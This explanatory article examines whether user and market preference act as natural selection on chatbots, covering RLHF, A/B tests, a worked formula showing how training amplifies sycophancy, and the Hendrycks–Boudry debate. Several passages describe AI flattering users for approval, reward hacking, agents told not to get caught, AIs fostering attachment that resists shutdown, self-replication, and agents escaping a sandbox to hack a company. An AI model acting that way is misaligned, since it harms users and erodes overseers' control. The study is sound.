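# User and Market Preference as Selection Pressure on Deployed Language Models

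## How user preference reaches a chatbot's behavior

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A company has trained it further to answer questions and hold a conversation. Companies that run chatbots collect a lot of data on what users like about them. Some of it comes from deliberate acts, such as clicking a thumbs-up icon or choosing between two replies shown side by side. The rest comes from ordinary use, such as how long a session lasts and whether the person comes back the next day. Developers use these data, called user signals, when they train a model and when they decide whether to release or keep it. The behavior of today's chatbots therefore depends in part on what earlier users favored.

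People describe this dependence in two ways. In one, borrowed from evolutionary biology, models vary, users and markets favor some over others, and the favored traits spread, so AI systems evolve as a population under selection. In the other, this is ordinary product development, in which a firm measures what customers like, changes the product, and can change it back. Judging between the two requires knowing how the process works, because preference enters it at several points and different people make the choices at each.

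### From raw text to a released product

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large amount of text taken mainly from the web. The resulting model has absorbed a lot of knowledge but is poor at conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 answers George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009, while a fully trained model stops after a two-sentence answer.

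Much of that difference comes from two further steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a smaller set of questions with good answers, and it learns the question-and-answer format. The second step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies and mark the better one. The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which replies people prefer and expresses the prediction as a score. The chatbot then writes many replies to practice prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely.

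The people who compare responses need not be users. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's method, in which customers supplied the prompts but OpenAI's labelers judged the responses. OpenAI later added clicks by ChatGPT users as a source of feedback. Preference is also not the only training signal. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines several reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit its published statement of intended behavior, and whether users like them. OpenAI sets the relative weights and describes getting them right as a difficult question.

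The same document describes what happens between training and release. Engineers test many small adjustments separately and then merge them into one candidate version. They run the candidate through sets of test questions on mathematics, coding and personality. Experienced staff talk with it at length and form an impression, a step they call a "vibe check". Safety evaluations follow. If the candidate still looks promising, the company runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a small random group of users and compares their thumbs up or down, side-by-side choices and patterns of use with everyone else's. Then staff decide whether to launch. This is one company's account of its practice at one date, and other developers may well work differently.

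A model's behavior can change after release. In about a year, OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Companies also eventually replace their models. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update to the style of GPT-5.2 Instant on February 10, 2026, and the removal of GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT three days later. The removal did not change outside programmers' access through OpenAI's developer interface, so a model can be unavailable in the product most people use and still run elsewhere.

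### Where preference acts, and who chooses

Preference can act at four stages: among replies in training, among candidate versions before release, among released models, and among firms.

The reward model's scores automatically determine which replies become more likely, without a person approving each one. People influence this selection indirectly: raters and users provide the judgments that train the reward model, and developers decide how much those judgments count.

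Company staff choose among candidate versions of a model. A/B tests give them evidence of what users prefer, which they can follow or override. How much this evidence can steer a model is debatable. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the influence is small because each trial yields only about one bit of information, a yes or no to one proposed update. Its author doubts that such tests had done much to shape models by the time of writing, but thinks this may be changing. One bit is a fair estimate for a single trial, but the effect can add up over a long series because each accepted change becomes part of the version that the next candidate has to beat. A single yes can also approve several changes at once, and the test will not show which of them users liked.

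Once a model is out, the public has more of a say. People switch between chatbots, businesses pick a model to build on, and votes on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, influence some of these decisions. But they choose from a menu that the developers write. Users can desert a model or flock to it, while the decision to withdraw it from a product belongs to the company that runs the product. (The exception is a model whose files the developer has published for download, since copies then sit on other people's machines.)

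Customers and investors choose among firms by where they put their money. A company that attracts both can afford to train more models, and one that attracts neither may disappear along with its methods. This is the least precise of the four stages, because a customer who picks a provider for its price or its chatbot's coding ability also gets the way that chatbot talks to users.

The stages also influence one another. Lambert describes a cycle in which developers quickly turn to RLHF to address product questions, because training is faster and cheaper there, and then bring successful changes back into earlier steps of training.

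### How far training amplifies a small preference

Training a chatbot only to maximize the reward model's score could push it into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score when the chatbot drifts away from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for replies like those it learned from, and without the penalty the chatbot may collapse into giving one high-scoring answer every time. Developers usually measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. A number written β (beta) sets the weight of the penalty, and a larger β keeps the chatbot closer to the starting model.

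Training then aims for the highest value of average reward minus β times the drift. That problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work. For each possible reply to a given prompt:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to." After the multiplication, dividing each result by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

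Suppose a user asks what the chatbot thinks of a weak business plan. The starting model gives a flattering reply 20% of the time and a candid one 80% of the time, and the reward model scores flattery 0.2 higher. Only the difference in reward affects the result, so we can set the candid reply's reward to 0 and the flattering reply's to 0.2. With β at 0.1, the flattering reply's weight is multiplied by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, which raises it from 0.2 to about 1.48. The candid reply's weight stays at 0.8, so flattery's share becomes 1.48 out of 2.28, or about 65%. Raising β to 0.2 would lower the multiplier to 2.7 and flattery's share to about 40%, while lowering β to 0.05 would raise the share to about 93%.

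A reward gap of 0.2 means that raters prefer the flattering reply only about 55% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that commonly links reward scores to human choices. Even this small lean can turn an occasional habit into the usual response, because training on preferences exaggerates the raters' split by an amount that depends on the developer's choice of β.

The result also depends on how often the original model flattered. If it did so 1% of the time, the same gap at β = 0.1 would raise the rate to about 7%. A reply with zero probability before training would still have zero probability afterward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the formula to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. They prove more generally that training makes a trait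 more common exactly when the trait is positively correlated with the exponential weight across the starting model's replies. In their account, optimization amplifies a bias already in the reward rather than creating one.

They also checked the direction of the effect with a simpler method, in which a model drafts several replies and the reward model picks the best. Drawing more drafts made the chosen reply more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had, on average, scored agreement with the user's mistake above correction, and less sycophantic where it had scored correction higher. The result supports the predicted direction of the effect more than its size. The exact formula assumes a reward model with unlimited data and a perfect optimizer, which real training only approximates. The 65% figure shows how sensitive the outcome is to β and the reward gap, and is not a forecast for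 any actual chatbot.

Successive updates can add up. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows mathematically that if each round of training starts from the previous round's model and keeps the same reward, several rounds have the same effect as one round with β divided by the number of rounds. In the example, two rounds at β = 0.2 raise flattery from 20% to 40% and then to 65%, the same level that one round at 0.1 would produce. The paper's experiments supported this equivalence for the reward model's score, but true quality was significantly higher with repeated restarts than with a single run at a lower β.

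Whether a commercial chatbot drifts in this way depends on which model each update starts from. OpenAI describes taking a pretrained base model and fine-tuning it afresh. In that case, a tendency to flatter would not accumulate directly from update to update. It could still carry over through the training examples, because existing models write some of them.

### Lewontin's conditions

Whether any of this deserves the name of natural selection depends on what the term requires. The usual reference is Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, where the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Later versions tidy up the wording, and they come to this:

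1. Variation: the members of a population differ in some trait.
2. Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents in that trait more than they resemble others.
3. Differential fitness: members with different variants of the trait survive or reproduce at different rates.

Where all three hold, the trait's average in the population will change, other things being equal. Lewontin's original version required instead that fitness itself be heritable. The philosopher of biology Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows that this requirement is stronger than necessary. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer brings any advantage.

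None of the listed principles involves genes. Lewontin thought they could apply to anything from molecules to ecosystems, and he left the mechanism of inheritance open, so it could be cultural. Godfrey-Smith adds that variation need not be random and that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. The deliberate changes engineers make to chatbots therefore do not rule out selection.

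Inheritance is the condition that most needs checking. Godfrey-Smith discusses a population in which disease kills some individuals and none reproduce. The mix of types changes, but he regards such culling as only part of natural selection. A company that discards one candidate model and releases another is culling in this sense. A full evolutionary step also requires later models to inherit the released model's traits, because developers build on that model or train on its output.

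Even when variation, inheritance and differential success are all present, they do not determine which traits will win. Lewontin points out that the principle of differential fitness does not specify the reason for the difference. Two strains of bacteria in a surplus of broth undergo selection if one merely divides faster. The exponential formula likewise does not specify what is rewarded, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same result for rewards based on human preference and for rewards based on checked correctness. If candor instead of flattery earned the extra 0.2 in the business-plan example, the three conditions would still hold, but at β = 0.1 flattery would fall from 20% to about 3% instead of rising. Showing that chatbots meet Lewontin's conditions therefore shows that some traits will gain ground on others, but establishing whether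 flattery is one of them requires evidence of what raters, users and customers actually reward.

Selection can favor a trait at one stage and work against it at another. Lewontin describes a mutation in the fungus *Aspergillus* that outcompetes its normal counterpart inside the organism, but organisms that carry only the mutant form die. Similarly, a flattering reply might score well with the reward model but lead the company to reject the candidate model that produces it, if the company's testers dislike the flattery.

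### Approval now and benefit later

Developers want a chatbot to be useful to people, but they can't measure usefulness directly, so they usually reward a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. Training uses raters' judgments as a proxy for what users would want, and a reward model's score as a proxy for those judgments.

Lambert describes a typical pattern of over-optimization in which training keeps raising the proxy score, but true quality improves at first and then declines. He connects this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The model has become better at earning the score, for instance by writing long, confident replies that help nobody, so the failure is different from simply memorizing the training data.

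User signals can mislead partly because they come before the consequences are known. A thumbs-up arrives within seconds of the reply, but the benefit or harm may take months to appear, and by then hardly anyone can trace it to a particular conversation. If the person with the weak business plan enjoys the praise, clicks thumbs-up and loses their savings the following year, the click remains in the data as a success. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the flattery in an April 2025 update to ChatGPT on too much focus on short-term feedback, and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

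Slower measures also have problems. Return visits may reflect habit as much as value, and a person can stay satisfied for a long time with advice that doesn't help them. Lambert considers behavioral signals, such as asking for a new reply or closing the tab, and warns that the more specific a reward is, the more likely reinforcement learning is to exploit it.

User approval and user benefit often coincide. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The two should stay close when users can check a reply immediately, for example by running code. They can differ most in personal advice, where users may have no way to tell a good answer from a pleasant one.

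## The view that markets already select among AI systems

A company that ignores what users like may lose them to a competitor that pays attention. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that such competition amounts to natural selection, and that humans will end up with less control over AI than they expect. The paper focuses mainly on future AI agents that act with little supervision, so its argument needs some adjustment to apply to chatbots.

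He makes four claims: AI systems vary, successors keep traits of their predecessors, people copy some systems more than others, and the systems that spread will tend to be selfish. The first three are Lewontin's conditions in slightly different words. The claim about selfishness does not follow from the other three and needs separate support.

### Variation, retention and competition

Hendrycks expects many AI systems rather than one, because militaries, corporations and individuals will each adapt a general model to their own purposes.

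Hendrycks calls inheritance "retention", and it only requires that each generation of AI copy, learn from or be influenced by an earlier one. A developer can modify an existing model or train a new one to imitate it. Hendrycks also counts models trained from scratch, because developers reuse the designs, datasets and training environments that worked before. By this standard, even OpenAI's practice of fine-tuning afresh from a base model involves retention, because the new model can learn to flatter as the old one did if the company keeps the same reward signals.

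The third condition concerns fitness, which Hendrycks defines as how widely a system spreads. He compares AI systems to other products. A supplier keeps improving a product that sells, and competitors imitate it, as they did with TikTok's short videos. An AI system is more likely to spread if it is useful or merely appears useful. Raters can only reward what they believe to be true, so training on their judgments can teach a model to tell people what they want to hear. Hendrycks made this point about sycophancy two years before the ChatGPT update of April 2025.

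Competition then pushes firms to adopt the systems that perform best, including ones they would otherwise avoid. Hendrycks imagines one company that orders its AI agent never to break the law and another that orders its agent not to get caught. The second agent will generally perform better because it has more options, so the stricter company becomes less competitive. His historical example is the move from Deep Blue to deep learning. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, used rules people could inspect. Deep learning programs learn for themselves, and even their makers struggle to explain the results. Developers gave up transparency because the new systems were stronger and more versatile. This is decent evidence that firms will trade some control for performance, but it doesn't show how much they would trade, or whether they would also accept a trait that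 customers complain about.

Hendrycks supports the three conditions with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 and which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is the amount of the trait a model has, w is the number of successors developers build from it, and w̄ is the average of w. Δz is the difference in the trait between a model and its successors, and E is the average over all models. The first term, the covariance between z and w divided by w̄, measures selection. The second term measures changes in the trait between models and their successors.

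Suppose one chatbot flatters users in 40% of replies and another in 20%, for an average of 30%. Developers build three successors from the first chatbot and one from the second. If the successors are exact copies, the average rises to 35%. But if engineers lower each successor's rate by five percentage points, the average stays at 30%, even though selection is equally strong in both cases.

The example shows a gap between two versions of Hendrycks's argument. In the main text, some resemblance between generations is enough. His appendix adapts a stricter version from Godfrey-Smith. In that version, the trait must help cause the difference in copying, and successors must keep the variation without a "developmental bias", a consistent push in one direction as the trait passes from one generation to the next. Engineers who correct flattery in each new version create such a push. Variation, retention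 and unequal copying therefore put pressure on the trait's average, but whether the average moves depends on what developers do between versions.

### From selection to selfishness

Hendrycks uses "selfish behavior" to mean behavior that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others. The behavior need not be intentional. A male lion that kills another male's cubs leaves more offspring of his own, and the behavior persists whether or not the lion understands why. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans.

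Evolution also produces cooperation, so Hendrycks has to explain why the usual mechanisms wouldn't produce it between AIs and people. Reciprocity, or returning favors, lasts only while each side has something to offer, and humans may have little to offer AIs that can do everything better. Kin selection favors relatives, and AIs resemble one another far more than they resemble us. Group selection makes members of a group kinder to each other and often crueler to outsiders. Moral reasoning might lead AIs to treat people well, but only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. Hendrycks allows that altruistic AIs might be the fittest, or that humans might always control which AIs are fittest, but he thinks both are unlikely unless people intervene.

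The reciprocity argument works the other way for today's chatbots. A chatbot spreads only if people use it and a company pays to run it, so humans still have nearly everything to offer. Selection can therefore favor traits that benefit both sides, such as writing code that works. A selfish trait, in Hendrycks's sense, would have to help the chatbot spread while harming its users or others. Flattery is a plausible candidate because it wins approval quickly and does its harm later. For present products, the claim about selfishness mostly depends on how often people reward a chatbot that only seems useful.

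Hendrycks's definition is also very broad. It covers AIs that make users addicted, AIs so charming that people object to switching them off, and AIs that take someone's job. An AI that takes someone's job could count as selfish even if society gains from the automation. Showing that markets favor selfish AI in this sense would not show that they favor the deceptive, power-seeking agents he fears most.

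### Selection among firms that plan ahead

Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) proposes that the market selects among firms by eliminating those that make losses and keeping those that make a profit, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. Textbooks assumed that firms maximize profit, but Alchian argued that a firm facing an uncertain future can't do this, because each action could lead to a range of outcomes and nobody knows in advance which one will happen. A similar problem arises with AI, where natural selection seems to be the wrong model because developers have quite a lot of foresight and evolution has none.

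He starts with an extreme case in which thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has gas stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still driving. They picked it by luck, though they may look wise. If someone moves the gas stations to another road, the pattern of traffic changes although no traveler has changed course.

In a second example, closer to real business, wages rise and every employer tells a researcher that they haven't adjusted their workforce. The average firm still ends up using less labor, a change the employers' answers don't reveal, because firms that already used less labor relative to machinery now have a cost advantage and more of them survive.

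Alchian then adds foresight back in. Firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and experiment. Some innovate by accident, when they copy a competitor badly and the mistake helps. He compares imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection. How common a practice becomes depends on the probability that someone tries it and the probability that it survives once tried.

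Intelligent developers mainly affect which candidate systems are produced. With A/B tests and a good understanding of their customers, they can produce much better candidates than random mutation would. Customers and competitors still have a large say in which candidates succeed. Suppose one company makes its chatbot warmer because a designer likes warmth, another does so after a test, and a third does so by mistake. If warmth keeps customers, all three companies gain, even if they are wrong about why people stayed, and others may copy them without knowing whether warmth was the reason for their success.

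Luck limits what we can learn from any one success. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the players' scores are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, by chance alone. Likewise, when one chatbot with a flattering personality is popular, we can infer little about whether the flattery made it popular unless we know how many flattering chatbots failed.

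Alchian's mechanism also depends on losses driving firms out of business. A company with patient investors can lose money for years and keep giving its chatbot a personality that customers dislike. During that time, it has to satisfy its investors more than the market.

According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of Alchian's article, both evolutionary and mainstream economists claim the article as their own. Evolutionary economists value its account of selection, while mainstream economists treat it as a defense of the idea that firms maximize profit. Both readings are possible because when a market keeps only profitable firms, the survivors can look as if they had optimized. Similarly, a flattering chatbot could come from deliberate optimization, market selection or both, and we can't tell which by looking at the product.

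Hendrycks responds by largely giving up the distinction between artificial and natural selection. He argues that the people nominally in charge of AI choose what keeps them competitive, so nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. He is right that competition narrows a firm's choices, but his conclusion goes too far, because if every decision made under competition counts as natural selection, no evidence that developers exercise control could count against his view. Alchian makes the weaker claim that firms do act with purpose, but the market would select among them even if they didn't.

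### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026 by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, discusses AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves evolve. The abstract describes two kinds of scenario. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Drawing on biology and on decades of experiments with evolving computer programs, the researchers conclude that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

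By these definitions, today's commercial chatbots mostly fit the breeder scenario. A company decides which models to train, release and withdraw, and no chatbot needs to copy itself to stay on the market. The three researchers' statements about timing fit this reading. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, announced that further developments "may soon" produce AI that meets all the criteria for Darwinian evolution. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), a later response to a critic, says that evolvable systems "may just be at the first steps." The researchers cite experiments in which current AI systems copied themselves, sometimes by breaking into other machines. They don't attribute this ability to evolution, but they think it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

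User preference makes the classification less clear. A cattle breeder both chooses the goal and picks the animals. A chatbot company controls which models are reproduced, but it takes part of its goal from millions of users, whose clicks it may not fully understand. Models that anyone can download are somewhat closer to an ecosystem, since outsiders can copy and modify them without the developer's permission, although people still do most of the copying.

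*Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, an article in The Brighter Side of News, summarizes researchers' concern that breeding AI also has dangers of its own. People breed plants and animals for traits like bigger fruit, more milk or a calmer temperament, which don't usually help an organism escape human management. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could weaken the advantage that keeps humans in charge. The researchers also think present language models can exploit the human desire for affection and attention.

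In their reply, Müller and colleagues add that developers of increasingly complex systems will have to judge them by their outward behavior, and such tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also see a trade-off between how useful a system is and how easily people can control it. Neither problem depends on selfishness. A breeder who selects for good test results can end up with a dangerous model even if that model has no tendency to spread itself. (Critics such as *The Selfish Machine* reply that developers can also select for docility and obedience.)

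### What the view predicts

Hendrycks says that anyone who considers natural selection negligible must show either that it won't happen or that it will be weak because AI systems adapt slowly, differ little and face little competition. Supporters of his view must also make it testable by stating in advance which trait will win and what will reward it. Otherwise, they could explain the spread of flattery by saying the market rewarded approval, and its disappearance by saying the market rewarded trust. Rana and Singh (2026) make a related complaint in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. They find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful, but hard to govern by until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

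If this view is right and users do reward flattery, a developer that removes it should either see it return in later versions or lose users to more flattering competitors. Companies should also end up with flattering models without planning to build them. The strongest evidence against this would be a developer that cut flattery, kept it low through several updates and lost few users as a result. A single quick correction would be weaker evidence, because the same pressure could still bring flattery back.

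Leaderboards are subject to Goodhart's law. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that lowered its cars' emissions only during official tests. For Chatbot Arena, the view predicts that developers who tune for votes will climb the rankings and win customers, and that others will copy their style even where it makes answers no more useful. The view would be weakened if customers paid little attention to the rankings. It would also be weakened if developers tuned special versions for the leaderboard and sold different ones, because the traits that won votes might then never reach later products.

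If markets select among AI systems, the companion apps that hold people's attention longest should grow and attract imitators. Hendrycks discusses Xiaoice, a Chinese service that offers a digital girlfriend and was worth over $1 billion when he wrote. He expects people who depend on such companions to resist having them switched off, so attachment would help keep the product running as well as help sell it. The prediction would fail if users drifted away from the most demanding apps, or if longer sessions cost companies more than they brought in. It would also fail if attachment led many users to protest when a company withdrew a model but had no effect on whether the model, or its manner, survived.

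## The view that these cases are product design under human control

When a company withdraws a chatbot that people were attached to, it decides which of its models will have successors, much as a breeder decides which animals will have young. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), uses this comparison to argue against Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, and say that many ordinary product markets do too. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, and it has produced many gentle dogs.

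### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Their argument uses Godfrey-Smith's 2009 framework of "Darwinian spaces", which places evolving populations along several dimensions, so that a population can be more or less Darwinian. Most computer viruses are a marginal case. They copy themselves, and some spread further than others, but the copies don't mutate, so selection has no new variants to act on.

One way product design can differ from natural selection is in whether variation is directed. In textbook cases of natural selection, mutations are mostly small and arise whether or not they would help the organism. Engineers change a model because they expect a particular effect, and they sometimes replace a whole design at once. Their understanding is incomplete, so they also rely on trial and error, as aircraft designers did, but their search is less blind than random mutation.

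Most animals inherit only from their parents, so their ancestry forms a branching tree. AI developers take ideas from competitors as well as from their own earlier models, so their lineages mix. Boudry and Friederich conclude that natural selection weakens as this mixing increases. That may be true of adaptations that build up slowly within one lineage, but borrowing could speed up the spread of a trait such as flattery, because a style that wins customers for one company can appear in a competitor's next model without any company going out of business.

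Proponents of this view give the most weight to who does the selecting. They argue that even if variation were random, an intelligent selector would decide which variants continue, and therefore which traits persist.

Another criterion in Godfrey-Smith's framework is how far success depends on an individual's own features. Boudry and Friederich say little about this for AI, but a chatbot that comes installed on a phone will gain users regardless of its manner.

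### Dogs and two senses of "natural selection"

The usual test of domestication in biology is whether humans control reproduction. Animals that escape and choose their own mates have gone feral, and house cats are only partly domesticated because most of them mate without supervision. Boudry and Friederich argue that today's AI systems count as domesticated under this test. People at OpenAI decided what to build and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models.

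Dogs show why control matters. Breeders of many kinds of dog favored meekness and obedience, and people killed dogs that attacked them or kept those dogs from breeding. Variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction were all present, yet the result was close to the opposite of selfishness. (Breeders of fighting dogs wanted aggression and got it, which supports the same point about whose wishes count.)

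Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He starts with Lewontin's minimal definition, which covers dog breeding, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses with a purpose. They agree with him that the difference matters little to biological theory, but argue that it is decisive for predicting whether AIs will become selfish or dominant.

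The accusation succeeds against the step from selection to selfishness, but it is weaker against a narrower claim about flattery. Boudry and Friederich argue against the idea that AIs will emerge that seek to survive and dominate. Chatbots can become flattering without any such drive, as long as users like flattery and a company responds to them. Boudry himself lists sycophancy among the results of domestication in his 2026 essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, where he writes that companies, regulators and consumers all push for obedient and helpful systems, to the point of making them annoyingly cautious and sycophantic.

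The domestication argument is also a reason to be careful about attributing strategies to chatbots. *The Selfish Machine* calls it gratuitous to say that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate people into breeding more spaniels by giving the dogs floppy ears, because the human liking for floppy ears already explains what happened. Likewise, if people liked a chatbot's flattery and the company kept the chatbot, it adds nothing to say that the chatbot flattered people in order to spread. The simpler account still leaves open whether people were better off with what they liked.

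### Airlines, reactors and cigarettes

Competition is the harder problem for this view. Boudry and Friederich concede that competing firms can produce an outcome that none of them intended, but they don't think it has to be dangerous. Airlines compete for passengers, and flying has become much safer. Passengers care about crashes, regulators set standards, and airlines investigate accidents thoroughly. A lapse can also ruin a company. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

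Their other example is nuclear power. Some early critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would weaken safety standards, but nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy, measured by deaths per unit of energy, even including the major accidents. They conclude that competition need not make a technology more dangerous, provided that customers, regulators and liability laws reward safety.

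Chatbots may not meet that condition. A plane crash is public and sudden, and everyone knows which airline was responsible, whereas the harm from flattering advice is private, slow and hard to trace. Boudry himself uses a less reassuring example, tobacco companies that designed cigarettes to be as appealing and addictive as possible, to show that such harm comes from people pursuing profit and not from blind evolution. The example also shows that competition for customers can make a product worse for those customers even when it is entirely under human control.

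In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Hendrycks to turn the argument about competition into a formal model with two assumptions. The first was that people, at least early on, will copy and recommend the AIs that please them. The second was that people can give AIs incentives, as an employer does with a worker whose effort is hard to observe, and can stop investing in AIs that do no useful work. Cowen wanted to model the human choices that determine how many successors each AI model has, but the Price equation in Hendrycks's paper takes that number as given.

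Cowen's assumption about pleasing people could support either side, and he admits that its long-run meaning is unclear. A toy calculation shows that it depends on how many harmed users recognize the harm. Suppose that flattery persuades five more users in every hundred to stay with a chatbot and harms ten others. If three of those ten link the harm to the chatbot and leave, flattery brings a net gain of two users, and a company that watches its user numbers will keep it. If eight leave, the same harm results in a net loss of three users.

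### What selection acts on in machine learning

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, questions the comparison with organisms more directly. He points out that biological selection acts on whole organisms. An animal that fails to keep itself alive usually leaves no descendants, so self-preservation underlies every other ability it has. In machine learning, he argues, selection acts on parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), designs and training methods, and it favors those that make the resulting system better at its tasks, which don't include its own survival.

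He adds that an organism that dies without offspring contributes nothing to later generations, while a training algorithm uses a model's errors to determine how to adjust it. Research teams can also freely adopt each other's useful inventions, whereas bats could not acquire wings from birds.

Drexler's description fits the selection of replies during training, but at later stages people choose among whole systems. An A/B test compares complete versions of a chatbot, and a customer who leaves gives up the whole product. Drexler allows for this when he writes that developers deploy systems according to how well they serve human purposes. His point about drives still holds, since a company can keep the version users prefer without giving it any desire to be kept.

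In *What Does AI Want?*, a second essay from 2026, Boudry quotes Drexler and goes further, claiming that a deployed model's future propagation in no way depends on how well it deceives people. This is too strong for a chatbot whose developer trains on user signals, because clicks on a pleasant but misleading reply can help shape the next model, even if the current one has no interests of its own.

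Drexler does not think the situation is safe either. He worries most about AI that evolves toward pleasing people, with catastrophic effects on their judgment and values. He cites social media algorithms, which companies optimized for engagement. In his view, these algorithms produced addiction and polarization while doing exactly what their designers had selected them to do. He and Hendrycks fear some of the same products, but Drexler traces the harm to metrics that people chose and could change.

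### The exchange of July 2026

In July 2026, PNAS published a short commentary by Boudry on *Evolvable AI*, with a reply from the paper's three authors. Both sides agreed that uncontrolled evolution among AI systems would be dangerous, but Boudry argued that *Evolvable AI* had overstated how close such evolution was.

In his longer essay, Boudry addresses an objection from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that "domestication" suggests one breeder in charge, when users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which models spread. A platform, for example, might select for engagement even if the original developer had selected for docility. Boudry replies that domestication can involve many breeders. Medieval crop varieties came from the separate and often unconscious decisions of thousands of farmers. He thinks having many selectors with different tastes also makes it less likely that all AIs will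 converge on one dangerous type, just as dogs have diverged into many breeds.

This reply works only if the selectors want different things, as shepherds and hunters needed different dogs. If most people respond to praise in much the same way, and most companies measure approval and return visits, even a large number of selectors could all push models in the same direction.

Boudry also answers the worry that selecting for intelligence will weaken human control. He says people have improved chess programs for decades, and the programs now far outplay the best grandmasters without becoming harder to control. But unlike a chess program, whose results don't depend on its owner's opinion, a chatbot talks to the people who rate it, so greater skill can help it win approval it hasn't earned.

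In their published response, Müller and colleagues appealed to the precautionary principle. As formulated for environmental damage in the 1992 Rio Declaration, the principle holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They also stood by their warning that people will judge complex systems only by outward behavior.

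Boudry later conceded that the researchers were probably right about outward behavior and that the practice carries risks, but he pointed out that people bred dogs this way for millennia without knowing any genetics. He rejected the precautionary principle as one-sided, arguing that it gives too little weight to the benefits lost by avoiding a new technology. He still endorsed the researchers' proposed ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild, so the two sides are closer on policy than in their arguments.

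The comparison with early breeding is less reassuring than Boudry makes it sound. *The Selfish Machine* notes that breeders who didn't understand inheritance sometimes got bad surprises, such as potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. This happened even though the breeders controlled reproduction throughout. The paper also says that a domesticated system need not be safe, and gives the example of a military that selects AI weapons for how well they kill.

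A reader of Boudry's second essay objected that OpenAI's agents had recently broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is a good reason to doubt that developers control everything their systems do. But domestication in Boudry's sense is about control over which systems reproduce, and a company can keep that control even if it loses control of a system's behavior.

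### Selection without a plan

Darwin's idea of unconscious selection does not fit either view well. In unconscious selection, people keep the animals they like best with no plan to alter the breed, whereas in methodical selection a breeder picks animals that come closer to a goal. A farmer who saves the pups of his best working dog wants another good dog. If his neighbors do the same for a century, they will have changed the breed without anyone deciding what it should become.

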